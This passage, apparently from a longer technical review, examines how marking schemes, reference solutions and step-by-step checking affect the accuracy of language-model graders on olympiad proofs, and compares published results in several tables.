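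The deductions cap the score at 6 if the proof does not justify the reduction, at 5 if the lemma is flawed, and at 3 if the proof stops after the pigeonhole step. A proof loses one point for a small gap, such as never using $r_1 \neq r_2$. It earns nothing for naming a theorem, trying particular polynomials or observing that the roots are not zero.

A proof that completes the first three steps and then quotes the lemma without proving it therefore gets 5 points. The scheme still leaves some room for judgement. A marker who considers an attempt to prove the lemma "incomplete" gives it 1 of the lemma's 2 points, for a total of 6, but a marker who calls the same attempt "flawed" must cap the score at 5.

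### How much each document adds

Ma and colleagues ran several 2025 models on ProofBench with four kinds of input: the problem and the proof alone, or together with the reference solution, the marking scheme, or both. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
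| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference solution alone improved o3's grading more than half as much as the marking scheme alone did. The reference barely improved DeepSeek-R1's grading, but the scheme cut its error by more than half.

Only o3 did best with both the marking scheme and the reference solution. Looser instructions may explain this, because the prompt with both documents allowed more flexibility, while the prompt with the scheme alone demanded exact adherence to it. When o3 had both documents and strict instructions, its error was 1.10, about the same as with the scheme alone. These differences are also no larger than the statistical uncertainty, about 0.13 points either way for o3, so there is little evidence that a reference solution helps a grader that already has a scheme.

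The extra material helps most on poor proofs. For proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 without context gave an average of 1.7 points too many. For proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer than it did with both documents, so its scores without context bunched towards the middle. One proof of a 2022 Putnam problem relied on an inequality that fails for some values. With both documents, o3 found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point, but without them it called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two versions differed most, and 80% of them combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error.

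They also found that o3 without context over-scored by 1.4 points on problems it could not solve well itself, and concluded that trouble solving a problem directly impairs the grading. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because proofs of hard problems tend to be poor, and o3 over-scores poor proofs anyway. A better test would compare o3's grading of equally poor proofs of easy and hard problems.

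A second set of proofs, written by two small models for 36 problems, clearly shows that the graders score too generously. About 70% of these proofs deserved 0, and the average correct score was about 0.85, so a grader that always answered 0 would have been off by about 0.85 points on average. Without a marking scheme or reference solution, o3 was off by 1.76 points, and with both it was off by 0.49. GPT-4o's error fell from 3.93 to 2.46, still far worse than answering 0 every time.

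### Why a scheme helps more than a reference

A reference solution shows one way to finish the problem but does not specify how many points unfinished work earns. In the running example, suppose a solution writes each number as a power of 2 times an odd number, counts the possible odd parts, and stops. A grader with only the reference can see that the pigeonhole step and the conclusion are missing, but it must guess whether the rest is worth 2 points or 5, while the marking scheme specifies 4.

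Mahdavi and colleagues separated the two effects in *RefGrader* (October 2025), a system that derives its own scheme for any problem with known solutions. They collected several solutions to each problem from an online forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro then works in five stages, with one call for each:

1. It groups the reference solutions by similarity.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof it has to grade.
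3. It breaks the matching reference solution into main ideas, with smaller steps under each.
4. It divides 7 points among the main ideas and sets rules for the smaller steps.
5. It grades the proof. It looks for errors directly, and also for statements that contradict the reference, which must be wrong. Then it matches the sound and unsound parts to the scheme.

Only stages 2 and 5 depend on the proof being graded, so a developer can store the results of the other stages and reuse them for every proof of the same problem.

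Mahdavi and colleagues also tried two other ways of dividing the points. One gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of, as rated by the model on a scale from 1 to 5. The other gives points for milestones, which are intermediate statements that the proof establishes, and accepts statements equivalent to those in the reference. The table shows mean absolute error, with quadratic weighted kappa in brackets, on MathArena proofs and on 90 proofs of problems from the IMO shortlist.

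| Grader | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, no reference | 2.32 (0.36) | 1.76 (0.43) |
| Matched reference, no scheme | 2.27 (0.42) | 1.58 (0.55) |
| Matched reference and derived scheme | 1.49 (0.67) | 1.26 (0.70) |
| Same, points by difficulty | 1.33 (0.72) | 1.19 (0.72) |
| Same, points by milestone | 1.26 (0.73) | 1.20 (0.71) |

On the MathArena proofs, giving the grader only a reference solution barely reduced its error relative to the human scores. The error was still higher than the 1.87 points that would result from giving every proof the average score. Adding the derived marking scheme brought the error well below 1.87 points.

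Most of the improvement came at the bottom of the scale. The single-call grader almost never gave less than 3, even to proofs that made no progress. A derived scheme lowered its scores for these proofs towards 0 and 1. The top of the scale had little room for improvement, because every version separated proofs worth 6 or 7 from the rest quite well.

The five stages use more computation than a single call, but this doesn't seem to explain the gain, because repeating the single call on the shortlist proofs and averaging the scores brought no consistent improvement. Combining the two ways of dividing points did worse than either alone. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the two conflict, because an idea's difficulty is specific to one solution, while several solutions can share a milestone.

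A marking scheme can also cause grading mistakes. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which their finished grader, based on o3 and given both a marking scheme and a reference solution, had repeatedly missed the expert score by at least two points. Some solutions had the same sections and lemmas as the scheme, and the grader gave credit for the resemblance although the central claim was false. In other cases, it could penalize a single error twice, by withholding the points for several checkpoints and then making a separate deduction, which reduced the score of a proof with substantial progress to 0.

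### Where the extra material helps little or hurts

Mahdavi and colleagues, in *Scaling Generative Verifiers* (November 2025), added marking schemes to the OPC prompt and asked for yes-or-no verdicts, again by majority vote over five gradings. Each cell of the table shows the result without a scheme, then with one. The last column is calculated from precision and acceptance, as in the previous section.

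| Proofs | Grader | Ordinary F1 | Acceptance of correct proofs | Flawed proofs accepted per 100 correct proofs in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | Qwen3-30B | 54.8% → 70.8% | 91.1% → 84.7% | 142 → 55 |
| ProofBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 76.0% → 79.9% | 78.5% → 79.9% | 28 → 20 |
| MathArena | Qwen3-30B | 37.2% → 39.3% | 100.0% → 99.9% | 337 → 308 |
| MathArena | GPT-OSS-120B | 63.1% → 61.4% | 99.2% → 99.9% | 115 → 125 |

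The marking scheme raised Qwen3-30B's error recall on ProofBench from about 60% to about 85%, but it also made the model reject a few more correct proofs. On the MathArena proofs, the scheme made little difference for either model. Mahdavi and colleagues call the overall gain slight and not significant, which fits the MathArena results but understates Qwen3-30B's improvement on ProofBench.

They report a similarly disappointing result with a stronger grader, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. It accepted 7 of 48 flawed proofs of the two hardest USAMO 2025 problems they tried, and giving it a correct solution did not fix this.

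Training with a marking scheme also had mixed results. On the MathArena proofs, Qwen3-30B reached an F1 of 73.4% when it received schemes only at test time, but 56.7% when it also trained with them. On ProofBench, it did better when it also trained with schemes, reaching 76.5% compared with 70.2%.

The clearest cases of harm come from Ospanov and colleagues (October 2026). Their test set, Trojan-Bench, is the 48 USAMO 2025 solutions with planted errors described earlier. They ran 14 model configurations on it, with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. Ten agreed more closely with the experts with the documents, and four agreed less closely. The table gives the average kappa of a single grading for some of the configurations.

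| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference and scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The drop for GPT-5-mini is within the variation between runs, but the drop for Qwen3.5-27B is well outside it. No model reached the experts' kappa of 0.76, with or without the documents. The best kappa with the usual methods was 0.66, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a majority vote over 16 gradings.

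Ospanov and colleagues read the smaller models' output and found that the models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content instead. The test set, Trojan-Bench, may be another reason. The documents made several graders more generous on it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning, for example, went from 2.5 points too harsh to 2.1 points too lenient. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the documents made graders less generous. The flawed solutions in Trojan-Bench are edited copies of the reference, so most of their lines match it, and a grader that checks for resemblance will find nearly every checkpoint. Proofs that models write from scratch seldom follow the reference so closely.

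Graders don't always enforce a strict marking scheme. In one *QEDBENCH* test, the scheme forbids theorems beyond the level of the course, such as L'Hôpital's rule where students must argue from the definition of a limit. The seven graders still passed between 34% and 75% of the proofs that should have failed.

### Partial credit and yes-or-no verdicts

Marking schemes may help mainly with partial credit and do little for yes-or-no verdicts, which could explain these mixed results. RefGrader's results fit this explanation, since even the single-call grader could pick out the nearly perfect proofs.

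An August 2026 study by Grayzel offers more evidence that graders need less help to reach a verdict. Every grader received a reference solution and the same general rubric for every problem, with four possible scores (0, 1, 6 and 7). Grayzel withheld the problem-specific marking schemes, so the study tests how well graders do with a reference solution but no such scheme.

On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, two cheap open models agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision as often as frontier models did. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 87.5% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 86.0%, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A third cheap model, Gemma-4-31B, agreed measurably less often, on 79.5%. Grading all 200 proofs cost \$0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and \$32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

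Because a sample of 200 is too small to show which of the leading models is best, Grayzel tested whether a cheap model might be more than 5 points worse than a frontier one. For GPT-OSS-120B against Claude Opus 4.7, the 90% confidence interval ran from 2 points worse to 6 points better, which rules out a gap that large. The GPT-OSS run was the best of four, but the conclusion also held for the average of the four.

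The frontier models were still better at ranking proofs by quality. Their scores had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap models. This gap may be due to the small sample, since the cheap models reached 0.70 to 0.74 on all 1,000 proofs.

Grayzel contrasts these results with those of Naik and colleagues, whose cheap graders had no reference and trailed frontier models by about 10% in accuracy. He suggests that a grader with a reference has less to work out itself. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two studies used different prompts, proofs and pass marks.

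A closer comparison leaves open whether GPT-OSS-120B needs a reference to give a verdict. Grayzel also ran this model on ProofBench with a reference and no scheme, and its F1 was 76.1%. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers*, it scored 76.0% on nearly the same proofs, with the same pass mark and no reference. The second figure comes from a majority vote over five gradings, which may have made up for the missing reference.

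Outside mathematics, the reference answer seems to matter more than the marking scheme. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had cheap models grade open-ended exam answers and found that removing the marking criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. An official exam answer probably shows a grader most of what a good answer should contain. But a proof can contain much of the reference solution and still fail at one step, and the grader then needs to know how many marks that step is worth.

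Partial credit can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3-30B gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and the marking scheme still removed more than 60% of its false acceptances on ProofBench.

### The strength of the model

A marking scheme may help a strong model less because the model can work out more of the problem alone. On ProofBench, adding a scheme raised Qwen3-30B's F1 by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 4. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adding one cut DeepSeek-R1's error by 1.54 points and o3's by 0.61.

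Models below a certain level, however, can't make good use of the material. A marking scheme reduced Llama-3.1-70B's error from 3.95 points to 3.19, which is still too large for the scores to be of much use. Qwen3-8B did badly on Trojan-Bench without the documents and worse with them. Models that can follow a solution but would struggle to find it seem to benefit most.

This pattern has exceptions. Kimi-K2.5 is far larger than Qwen3-8B, yet it also lost accuracy on Trojan-Bench, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is built for speed, gained a lot. Whether the model reasons before answering can matter more than whether it has the documents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a kappa of 0.40 when it reasoned without the documents and 0.23 when it had the documents but did not reason. Grayzel also found that GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with human verdicts rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest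 setting.

### Sharing the human markers' scheme

In ProofBench, the human experts and the grader used the same marking schemes. Some of the grader's measured accuracy could therefore come from sharing the experts' conventions, such as giving 2 points for a step where another scheme would give 3.

Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the schemes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the originals, write new ones with the same prompt, and had o3 write another set. When o3 graded with the reference solution and the original schemes, its error was 0.96 points. It rose to 1.16 with Gemini's new schemes and to 1.20 with o3's. Gemini's new schemes should be about as good as its originals on average, so most of the increase in error probably comes from o3 no longer using the same scheme as the experts.

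Even so, the new schemes were better than none. With only the reference solution, o3's error was 1.33. The original schemes reduced this by 0.37 points and Gemini's replacements by 0.17, so roughly half of the original schemes' advantage over the reference alone depended on their being the ones the human markers had used.

RefGrader also shows that a marking scheme can help a grader even when the human graders didn't use the same scheme. It derived its schemes from forum solutions. The experts who scored the MathArena proofs used their own schemes, and the humans who scored the shortlist proofs used only general definitions of four grades. The derived schemes reduced the error substantially on both sets.

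A shared marking scheme does not guarantee better grading either. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers*, the graders received MathArena's schemes for the MathArena proofs, but their verdicts hardly improved.

The swap test gives the more realistic estimate for a developer who writes schemes for new problems. New human markers would not be working from the developer's scheme, so a grader like o3 would probably be off by about 1.2 points on the same kind of proof. To reproduce the marks of a particular competition, it is worth asking the organisers for their marking scheme.

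## Crediting correct proofs that take another route

A correct proof that takes another route can miss most of the checkpoints in a marking scheme, so many prompts tell the grader to match each step to the checkpoint with the same logical role. This works when the two routes are similar, but it can still lead the grader to deduct marks from a complete proof.

### Marking candidate A twice

If a grader applies the running example's scheme literally, candidate A, the valid induction proof, gets at most 1 point, for reaching the conclusion.

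The table shows what happens if the grader looks for steps with the same role.

| Checkpoint | Points | Role in the reference solution | Counterpart in candidate A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | 2 | Groups the numbers so that, of any two in a group, one divides the other | None |
| Counting odd parts | 2 | Shows that there are more numbers than groups | Counts $n+1$ numbers from 1 to $2n$, enough for the induction hypothesis |
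| Pigeonhole step | 2 | Guarantees two numbers in one group | Applies the hypothesis, which guarantees a pair |
| Conclusion | 1 | One of the two numbers divides the other | Finds such a pair in the original selection |

Candidate A now gets 5 points, which is still too low for a complete proof. It never groups the numbers, so it has nothing to match the factorisation. No checkpoint covers its main idea, which is to add $n+1$ to the list and later replace it with $2n+2$. A generous grader might award the factorisation's 2 points for this idea because each is the clever part of its proof, but that matches the steps by importance rather than by role.

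Mapping also gives too much credit to candidate C, which leaves out the case where the selection contains both $2n+1$ and $2n+2$. In the easy case, C counts the numbers correctly and applies the hypothesis, so it earns 4 points, or 5 if the grader accepts its conclusion. The scheme has no checkpoint for the hard case, so C loses almost no points for leaving it out. Candidate B is easier to catch, because it applies the hypothesis to only $n$ numbers and fails the counting checkpoint.

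Mapping works much better on USAMO 2025 Problem 2, the polynomial problem from the previous section. The reference solution first discards all but $k+1$ of the roots. In *Report on the 54th Annual USA Mathematical Olympiad*, Bajnok, Berman and Treviño keep all the roots at the start and prove that a polynomial of degree $d$ with a nonzero constant term and $d$ distinct real roots has a divisor of degree $d-1$ with no zero coefficients. If all the roots of $P$ were real, applying this result $n-k$ times would give a divisor of degree $k$ with no zero coefficients, which contradicts the assumption in the problem.

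Under mapping, this proof gets 7 points because its repeated step does the same job as the reduction, which is worth 1 point. A literal grader might withhold that point and give the proof 6. The rest of the proof uses the same pigeonhole argument and the same neighbouring zeros. It finishes with Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of real roots by counting sign changes. The scheme explicitly accepts this as an alternative to Rolle's theorem.

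### Flexible and strict instructions

Ma and colleagues tested how much freedom a grader should have when it receives both the reference solution and the marking scheme. Their 2025 experiment compared three styles of instruction:

- The flexible prompt puts mathematical validity first and treats the scheme as advice. The grader maps valid alternative steps to equivalent checkpoints. It applies a deduction only if the fault actually occurs, and does not penalise a proof for omitting a step that its own method doesn't need.
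- The strict prompt requires the grader to assign points according to the scheme. It still describes the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution".
- The basic prompt gives little guidance on how to use the two documents.

The table compares the flexible and strict styles on ProofBench. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the grader ranks a problem's proofs in the same order as the experts and −1 when it reverses the order.

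| Grader | Mean absolute error, flexible → strict | Bias, flexible → strict | Rank agreement, flexible → strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 → 1.10 | −0.01 → −0.30 | 0.50 → 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 → 1.27 | +0.76 → +0.40 | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 → 1.23 | +0.63 → +0.32 | 0.53 → 0.48 |

o3 made smaller errors with the flexible style, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro made smaller errors with the strict style. The basic style was never the most accurate. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strong model can reliably match a different derivation to the checkpoints, while a weaker one given the same freedom gives undeserved credit.

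The biases fit this explanation, but they also suggest a simpler one, which is that strict instructions lowered all three models' scores by a similar amount (0.30 to 0.37 points on average). This helped the two models that had been too generous and hurt o3, which had almost no bias. The strict instructions also made all three models worse at ranking the proofs. If generosity is the main problem, adjusting a weaker model's scores afterwards might work as well as making it follow the scheme literally. The differences in mean absolute error are only about as large as the statistical uncertainty in each figure.

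*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) compared a fixed list of required steps with a flexible rubric meant to credit uncommon but valid approaches. Scores were sometimes lower under the flexible rubric, when individually correct steps did not fit together.

### What caused the largest errors

Ma and colleagues' finished grader combines five gradings that o3 produced using the flexible prompt. It scored 10.8% of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. These percentages appear to be out of all 435 proofs, which would mean about 47 and 53 proofs.

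In the 50 badly graded proofs that Ma and colleagues read, the grader gave too much credit in two situations besides resemblance to the scheme:

- It treated fatal errors as missing details. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 claimed that a certain function is never negative. Counterexamples show that it can be, so the whole argument fails, but the grader tended to give partial credit for errors of this kind.
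- It trusted elaborate methods without checking that they applied. Gemini's proof of a 2023 problem relied on a height function, but never showed that the paths involved do not cross.

Besides penalising one flaw twice, the grader gave too little credit for other reasons. Some solutions began with a failed attempt before restarting with a valid proof. Human markers judged only the final proof, but the grader also deducted marks for the earlier errors. The grader also penalised some small slips too heavily. One solution mislabelled a point in an otherwise valid coordinate argument, and the grader treated everything after that as unjustified.

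The listed causes do not include an unfamiliar route. The flexible prompt might handle alternative proofs well, or there might have been few correct proofs among the 50 that took another route. Ma and colleagues did not label the proofs by route, so their review doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What human markers do

Chen (2025) explains in *Guidance for problem captains* that an olympiad marking scheme should settle the score for most "normal" papers. If a student finds a completely different solution, the problem captain, who is in charge of marking that problem, decides how many marks it gets. Because one person makes all these decisions, unusual papers are marked consistently.

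For problems with several known approaches, Chen recommends writing a separate scheme for each broad class of approach and usually scoring each paper on the scheme that gives it the most points. Ma and colleagues' schemes use parallel chains in a similar way. Chen's example for a 2021 number theory problem has separate lists for two official solutions, and both give 7 points for a complete solution, so graders don't have to award a complete proof's marks one checkpoint at a time.

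Olympiad markers traditionally start by deciding whether a student has essentially solved the problem. If so, the solution usually gets 5 to 7 points, and if not, 0 to 2. Bajnok and colleagues report that only one of 272 students got 3 or 4 points on USAMO 2025 Problem 2, which fits this pattern closely. A proof can be complete whatever route it takes, so this approach protects alternative proofs better than adding up points for checkpoints.

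A proof by another route is less protected if it is unfinished. At the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, for which Chen wrote his guidance, an incomplete coordinate calculation usually earns points only for the geometric facts it establishes. A student who is halfway through a valid calculation can therefore score less than one who is halfway through the official solution.

The competitions also have procedures for disputed marks. At USEMO (the Ersatz olympiad), two or three graders read each submission and must agree on the score. At EGMO (the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad), the jury approves the marking schemes in advance, and the appeal committee must follow them unless the jury's chair and the chief coordinator approve a change.

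People who label proofs for testing graders can also credit proofs that differ from the reference solution. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, the guide for judges of the Open Proof Corpus, describes the reference solution as an aid to understanding the problem and tells judges to count any valid approach as correct.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Several reference solutions

Like Chen's separate schemes, this gives each known route its own checkpoints. For the running example, a scheme for the induction proof could give 1 point for the base case, 1 for the easy case, 3 for adding $n+1$ to the list and 2 for turning the resulting pair into one from the original selection. Candidate A would get all 7 points, and B and C would get 2 each.

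RefGrader, from Mahdavi and colleagues, automates this by matching each proof to the closest known solutions. They argue that a grader that can't solve the problem by the route attempted in the proof may struggle to give fair partial credit, even if it can solve the problem another way. However, they did not compare a matched reference with an arbitrary one, so their results don't show how much the matching contributes.

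The main difficulty is finding the solutions. Old olympiad problems have many on public forums, but a new problem may have only one. A language model could write more, but some might be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform, avoids this risk with a scheme-writing prompt that allows parallel routes only when the official solution includes them, so the resulting schemes cover fewer valid proofs.

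#### Checkpoints stated as logical roles

A marking scheme can also describe what a step must achieve rather than how to achieve it, as RefGrader's milestones do. Ma and colleagues' flexible prompt leaves the grader to match the proof to the scheme. *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on training a small model to write proofs, includes a grading prompt with much the same policy.

This takes little effort, but it works only if the proofs have comparable intermediate steps. Candidate A never proves anything equivalent to the grouping by odd parts. One could replace that checkpoint with "find the idea that forces a pair to exist", but that is too vague to help the grader much in scoring unfinished work.

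#### A validity check before the scheme

A separate call could first check whether the proof is complete and correct, without access to the scheme or the reference. A proof that passes would get 7 points, and the scheme would apply only to proofs that fail. Candidate A would get full marks as long as the first call recognised it as valid.

Any flawed proof that passes the validity check also gets full marks. GPT-5.5 accepted about 27% of the flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' hard university-level test. A validity check that lenient would make the scores unreliable. Developers could reduce these errors by sending a proof to a human whenever the validity check and the marking scheme disagree strongly, much as markers refer unusual papers to the problem captain.

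Ma and colleagues tried a related design, in which one call checks whether the proof is correct and lists its errors, and a second uses that report to give a score. The scoring error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points for o4-mini and from 1.36 to 1.30 for DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3. The second call could still mark down a proof that the first had accepted, so their results don't test the design described above.

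#### Full marks for any complete proof

The simplest remedy is a rule in the grading prompt. Luong and colleagues tell their grader to give 7 points to any complete, correct and rigorous solution, even if it also contains abandoned wrong attempts. The rule needs no extra model call, but the grader still sees the marking scheme while judging the proof, and the scheme may influence its judgement.

It doesn't protect unfinished proofs. The same prompt gives the single point for partial progress only if the guidelines explicitly mention that progress, so a good start on an unlisted route would get 0. This is a harsher version of how human graders treat unfinished calculations.

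### What the measurements leave out

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to label correct proofs by route and report how often graders reject the alternative ones. *SLMJury* (2026) comes closest to direct evidence. Its three best small graders, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition problems because of uncommon notation or non-standard derivations, but it does not report how often they did so. Across all tasks, about 60–65% of these graders' mistakes were false acceptances.

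A low average error can hide a grader's failure to credit alternative proofs. Suppose 2 of every 100 test proofs are correct but take another route. A flexible grader gives both the full 7 points, and a strict one gives both 1 point, which adds 0.12 points to its mean absolute error. If the strict grader is 0.25 points more accurate on each of the other 98 proofs, its overall error is still about 0.125 points lower. A grader could therefore improve roughly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with strict instructions while failing every alternative proof.

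The overall acceptance rate for correct proofs has the same weakness. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that the grader from Luong and colleagues accepted 91.67% of correct proofs. If a tenth of those correct proofs took another route, the grader could have rejected five out of six of them and still had that overall rate.

The usual test sets can't settle the question as they stand. Dekoninck and colleagues did not label the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus by route. Trojan-Bench, from Ospanov and colleagues, is even less suitable because its human-made proofs are edited reference solutions. In their synthetic training set, Ospanov and colleagues also let the model closely paraphrase the reference when writing proofs meant to earn full marks. A grader trained on such proofs might learn to expect the same route as the reference, though they did not test for this.

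A direct test would need correct proofs of the same problems by two clearly different routes. The grader would mark every proof twice, once with the reference solution and marking scheme for each route. Each proof would follow the reference's route in one round and a different route in the other, so the test could separate the effect of departing from the reference from the difficulty of the proof.

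## Checking the proof step by step

A step-level grader checks whether each step of a proof follows from what came before it. It needs no reference solution, so it doesn't compare the proof's approach with an official one. The drawback is that a correct proof must pass many separate checks, and one mistaken objection is enough to reject it.

### The procedure

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers* (November 2025), Mahdavi and colleagues tested a simple version:

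1. The model divides the proof into steps by inserting separators.
2. For each step, a new prompt highlights that step and asks the model whether it is correct.
3. The grader accepts the proof only if every step passes.

Checking a step that contains a page of argument is as hard as grading a whole proof. Single-sentence steps give the model less to examine at a time, but the proof then has more checks to pass. A grader can adjust the step size as it goes, either by splitting any step that turns out to be too coarse or by starting with the whole proof and dividing it progressively.

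The model also needs some of the earlier text. It can't check an appeal to "the induction hypothesis" without the hypothesis itself. Showing the whole proof provides this context, but a confidently stated conclusion later in the proof may make a weak step look sound. Showing only the facts that the step relies on avoids that problem, but a person or program must select those facts and may select the wrong ones.

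Most designs judge each step assuming that the earlier ones hold. If every step passes and none relies on a later one, the whole proof is established, because the first step follows from the problem, the second from the problem and the first, and so on. The grader must still track where each fact applies, since a claim proved inside one case can't be used in the next. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in a formal setting. It turns textbook solutions into an average of 8.66 formal statements per exercise, and each statement may use the earlier ones as premises even if they haven't been proved yet. The test measures whether models can prove such steps, not whether they notice invalid ones.

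Hard2Verify, the step-labelled test set from Pandit and colleagues, uses a harsher rule, under which a step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong even if its own logic is valid. The correct verdict on the whole proof is the same under either rule, because the original mistake is enough to fail it. But under the harsher rule, a grader must flag more steps to get a good score.

### How false alarms add up

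Suppose a correct proof has $m$ steps, and the grader wrongly objects to each one with probability $f$. Each step then passes with probability $1-f$. If the false alarms are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the whole proof passes with probability

$$(1-f)^m.$$

A grader that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps passes a correct 20-step proof only 36% of the time. If it wrongly flags 1%, it passes the proof 82% of the time. It would need to lower that rate to about 0.5% to accept 90% of such proofs.

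Smaller steps help only if they are much easier to judge. Cutting every step in two doubles the number of steps $m$, so the false-alarm rate per step has to fall by about half just to keep the same acceptance rate.

False alarms also make a grader look better at finding errors than it is. Suppose a flawed proof has one wrong step, which the grader catches with probability $d$. The grader accepts the proof only if it misses that step and raises no alarm on the other $m-1$. Its error recall is therefore

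$$1-(1-d)(1-f)^{m-1}.$$

If $d$ is 60%, $f$ is 5% and $m$ is 20, error recall is 85%. Of those 85 percentage points, 25 come from proofs in which the grader missed the real error and rejected the proof because it objected to a correct step.

False alarms often cluster, for example because a model tends to flag steps written in one author's terse style. If some correct proofs attract many alarms and others attract none, more of them pass than the formula predicts from the average rate, because the formula assumes that alarms are independent.

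### The test on ProofBench

Mahdavi and colleagues compared their step-level grader with an ordinary holistic one on 429 ProofBench proofs. Both used GPT-OSS-120B and a majority vote over five gradings. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Holistic | Step-level |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 73.6% | 89.4% |
| Acceptance of correct proofs | 78.5% | 36.4% |
| Agreement with human verdicts | 89.1% | 85.1% |
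| Error recall | about 92% | about 99% |

The figures imply that about 94 of the proofs were correct. Checking step by step prevented about 22 false acceptances but added about 40 false rejections, so overall accuracy fell. Mahdavi and colleagues blame the rule that every step must pass. Under the formula, a false-alarm rate of only 4.9% per step over 20 independent steps, or 9.6% over 10, would be enough to produce the same 36% acceptance rate.

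The step-level grader may still be the better choice for searching a large pile of mostly wrong proofs, if losing nearly two-thirds of the correct ones is acceptable. If only 5% of the proofs were correct and each grader's error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 34% for the holistic grader and 61% for the step-level one.

A developer may be able to get a similar effect with less computation by grading whole proofs with a stricter prompt. With the strict GIMO prompt, the same model reached 95% precision on the same test set and accepted 26% of the correct proofs. The step-level grader's results fall between these and the ordinary holistic grader's, so its higher precision may come mostly from being stricter.

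### Missing cases and alternative routes

Candidate B should fail at one step, where it applies the induction hypothesis to $n$ numbers instead of $n+1$. A grader that sees the hypothesis next to this step only has to compare two counts, and it has less opportunity to supply candidate A's repair itself as it reads on.

The error in Candidate C is harder to catch. The proof omits the case with both $2n+1$ and $2n+2$, so it has no step for that case that a grader could check. The only unjustified step is the concluding sentence, which says that the claim now holds for $n+1$. A grader will accept the proof if it treats this sentence as a summary or checks only that it agrees with the preceding paragraph.

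The human annotators of Hard2Verify faced the same difficulty. Pandit and colleagues instructed them to mark the conclusion as wrong when the main argument misses a case, since there is no concrete step to mark. Models can overlook such gaps. In one solution to a problem from the 2024 IMO shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 split the argument into cases but left out a branch. The human annotators noticed the omission, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

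A step-level grader should therefore always check the conclusion separately. It should compare the original problem with the results proved so far, each with its conditions, and decide whether those results cover everything the problem requires. Candidate C would then fail, because its only result applies to selections with at most one of the two largest numbers.

The step-level grader, like a holistic one, deducts no marks from Candidate A, the valid alternative proof, for taking a different approach. It checks only whether A's pair of numbers exists and whether A correctly converts it into a pair from the original selection.

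Step checking can still indirectly penalize an alternative proof that is longer than the official one. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, a correct proof passes 82% of the time if it has 10 steps and 67% if it has 20. An alternative proof may also rely on facts that the model does not recognize, which makes false alarms more likely.

### Results on human-labelled steps

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on Hard2Verify, whose 200 solutions average 9.3 steps each. The general-purpose models saw the whole solution, already divided into steps, and labelled all the steps in one call. Under the all-steps rule, a solution counted as correct only if every step was labelled correct. By the human labels, 42 of the 200 solutions were correct.

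The table gives results for five models. The last column, calculated from published accuracy figures, is the share of flawed solutions in which the model correctly identified the first wrong step.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 93.7% | 67.7% |
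| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 88.1% | 79.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 97.6% | 58.9% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 97.6% | 20.3% | 6.3% |

Splitting a proof into steps does not help much if the model can't recognise an error. GPT-4.1 flagged only about one wrong step in seven. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B, whose balanced F1 on single steps rose from 61.5% at low reasoning effort to 74.6% at high effort.

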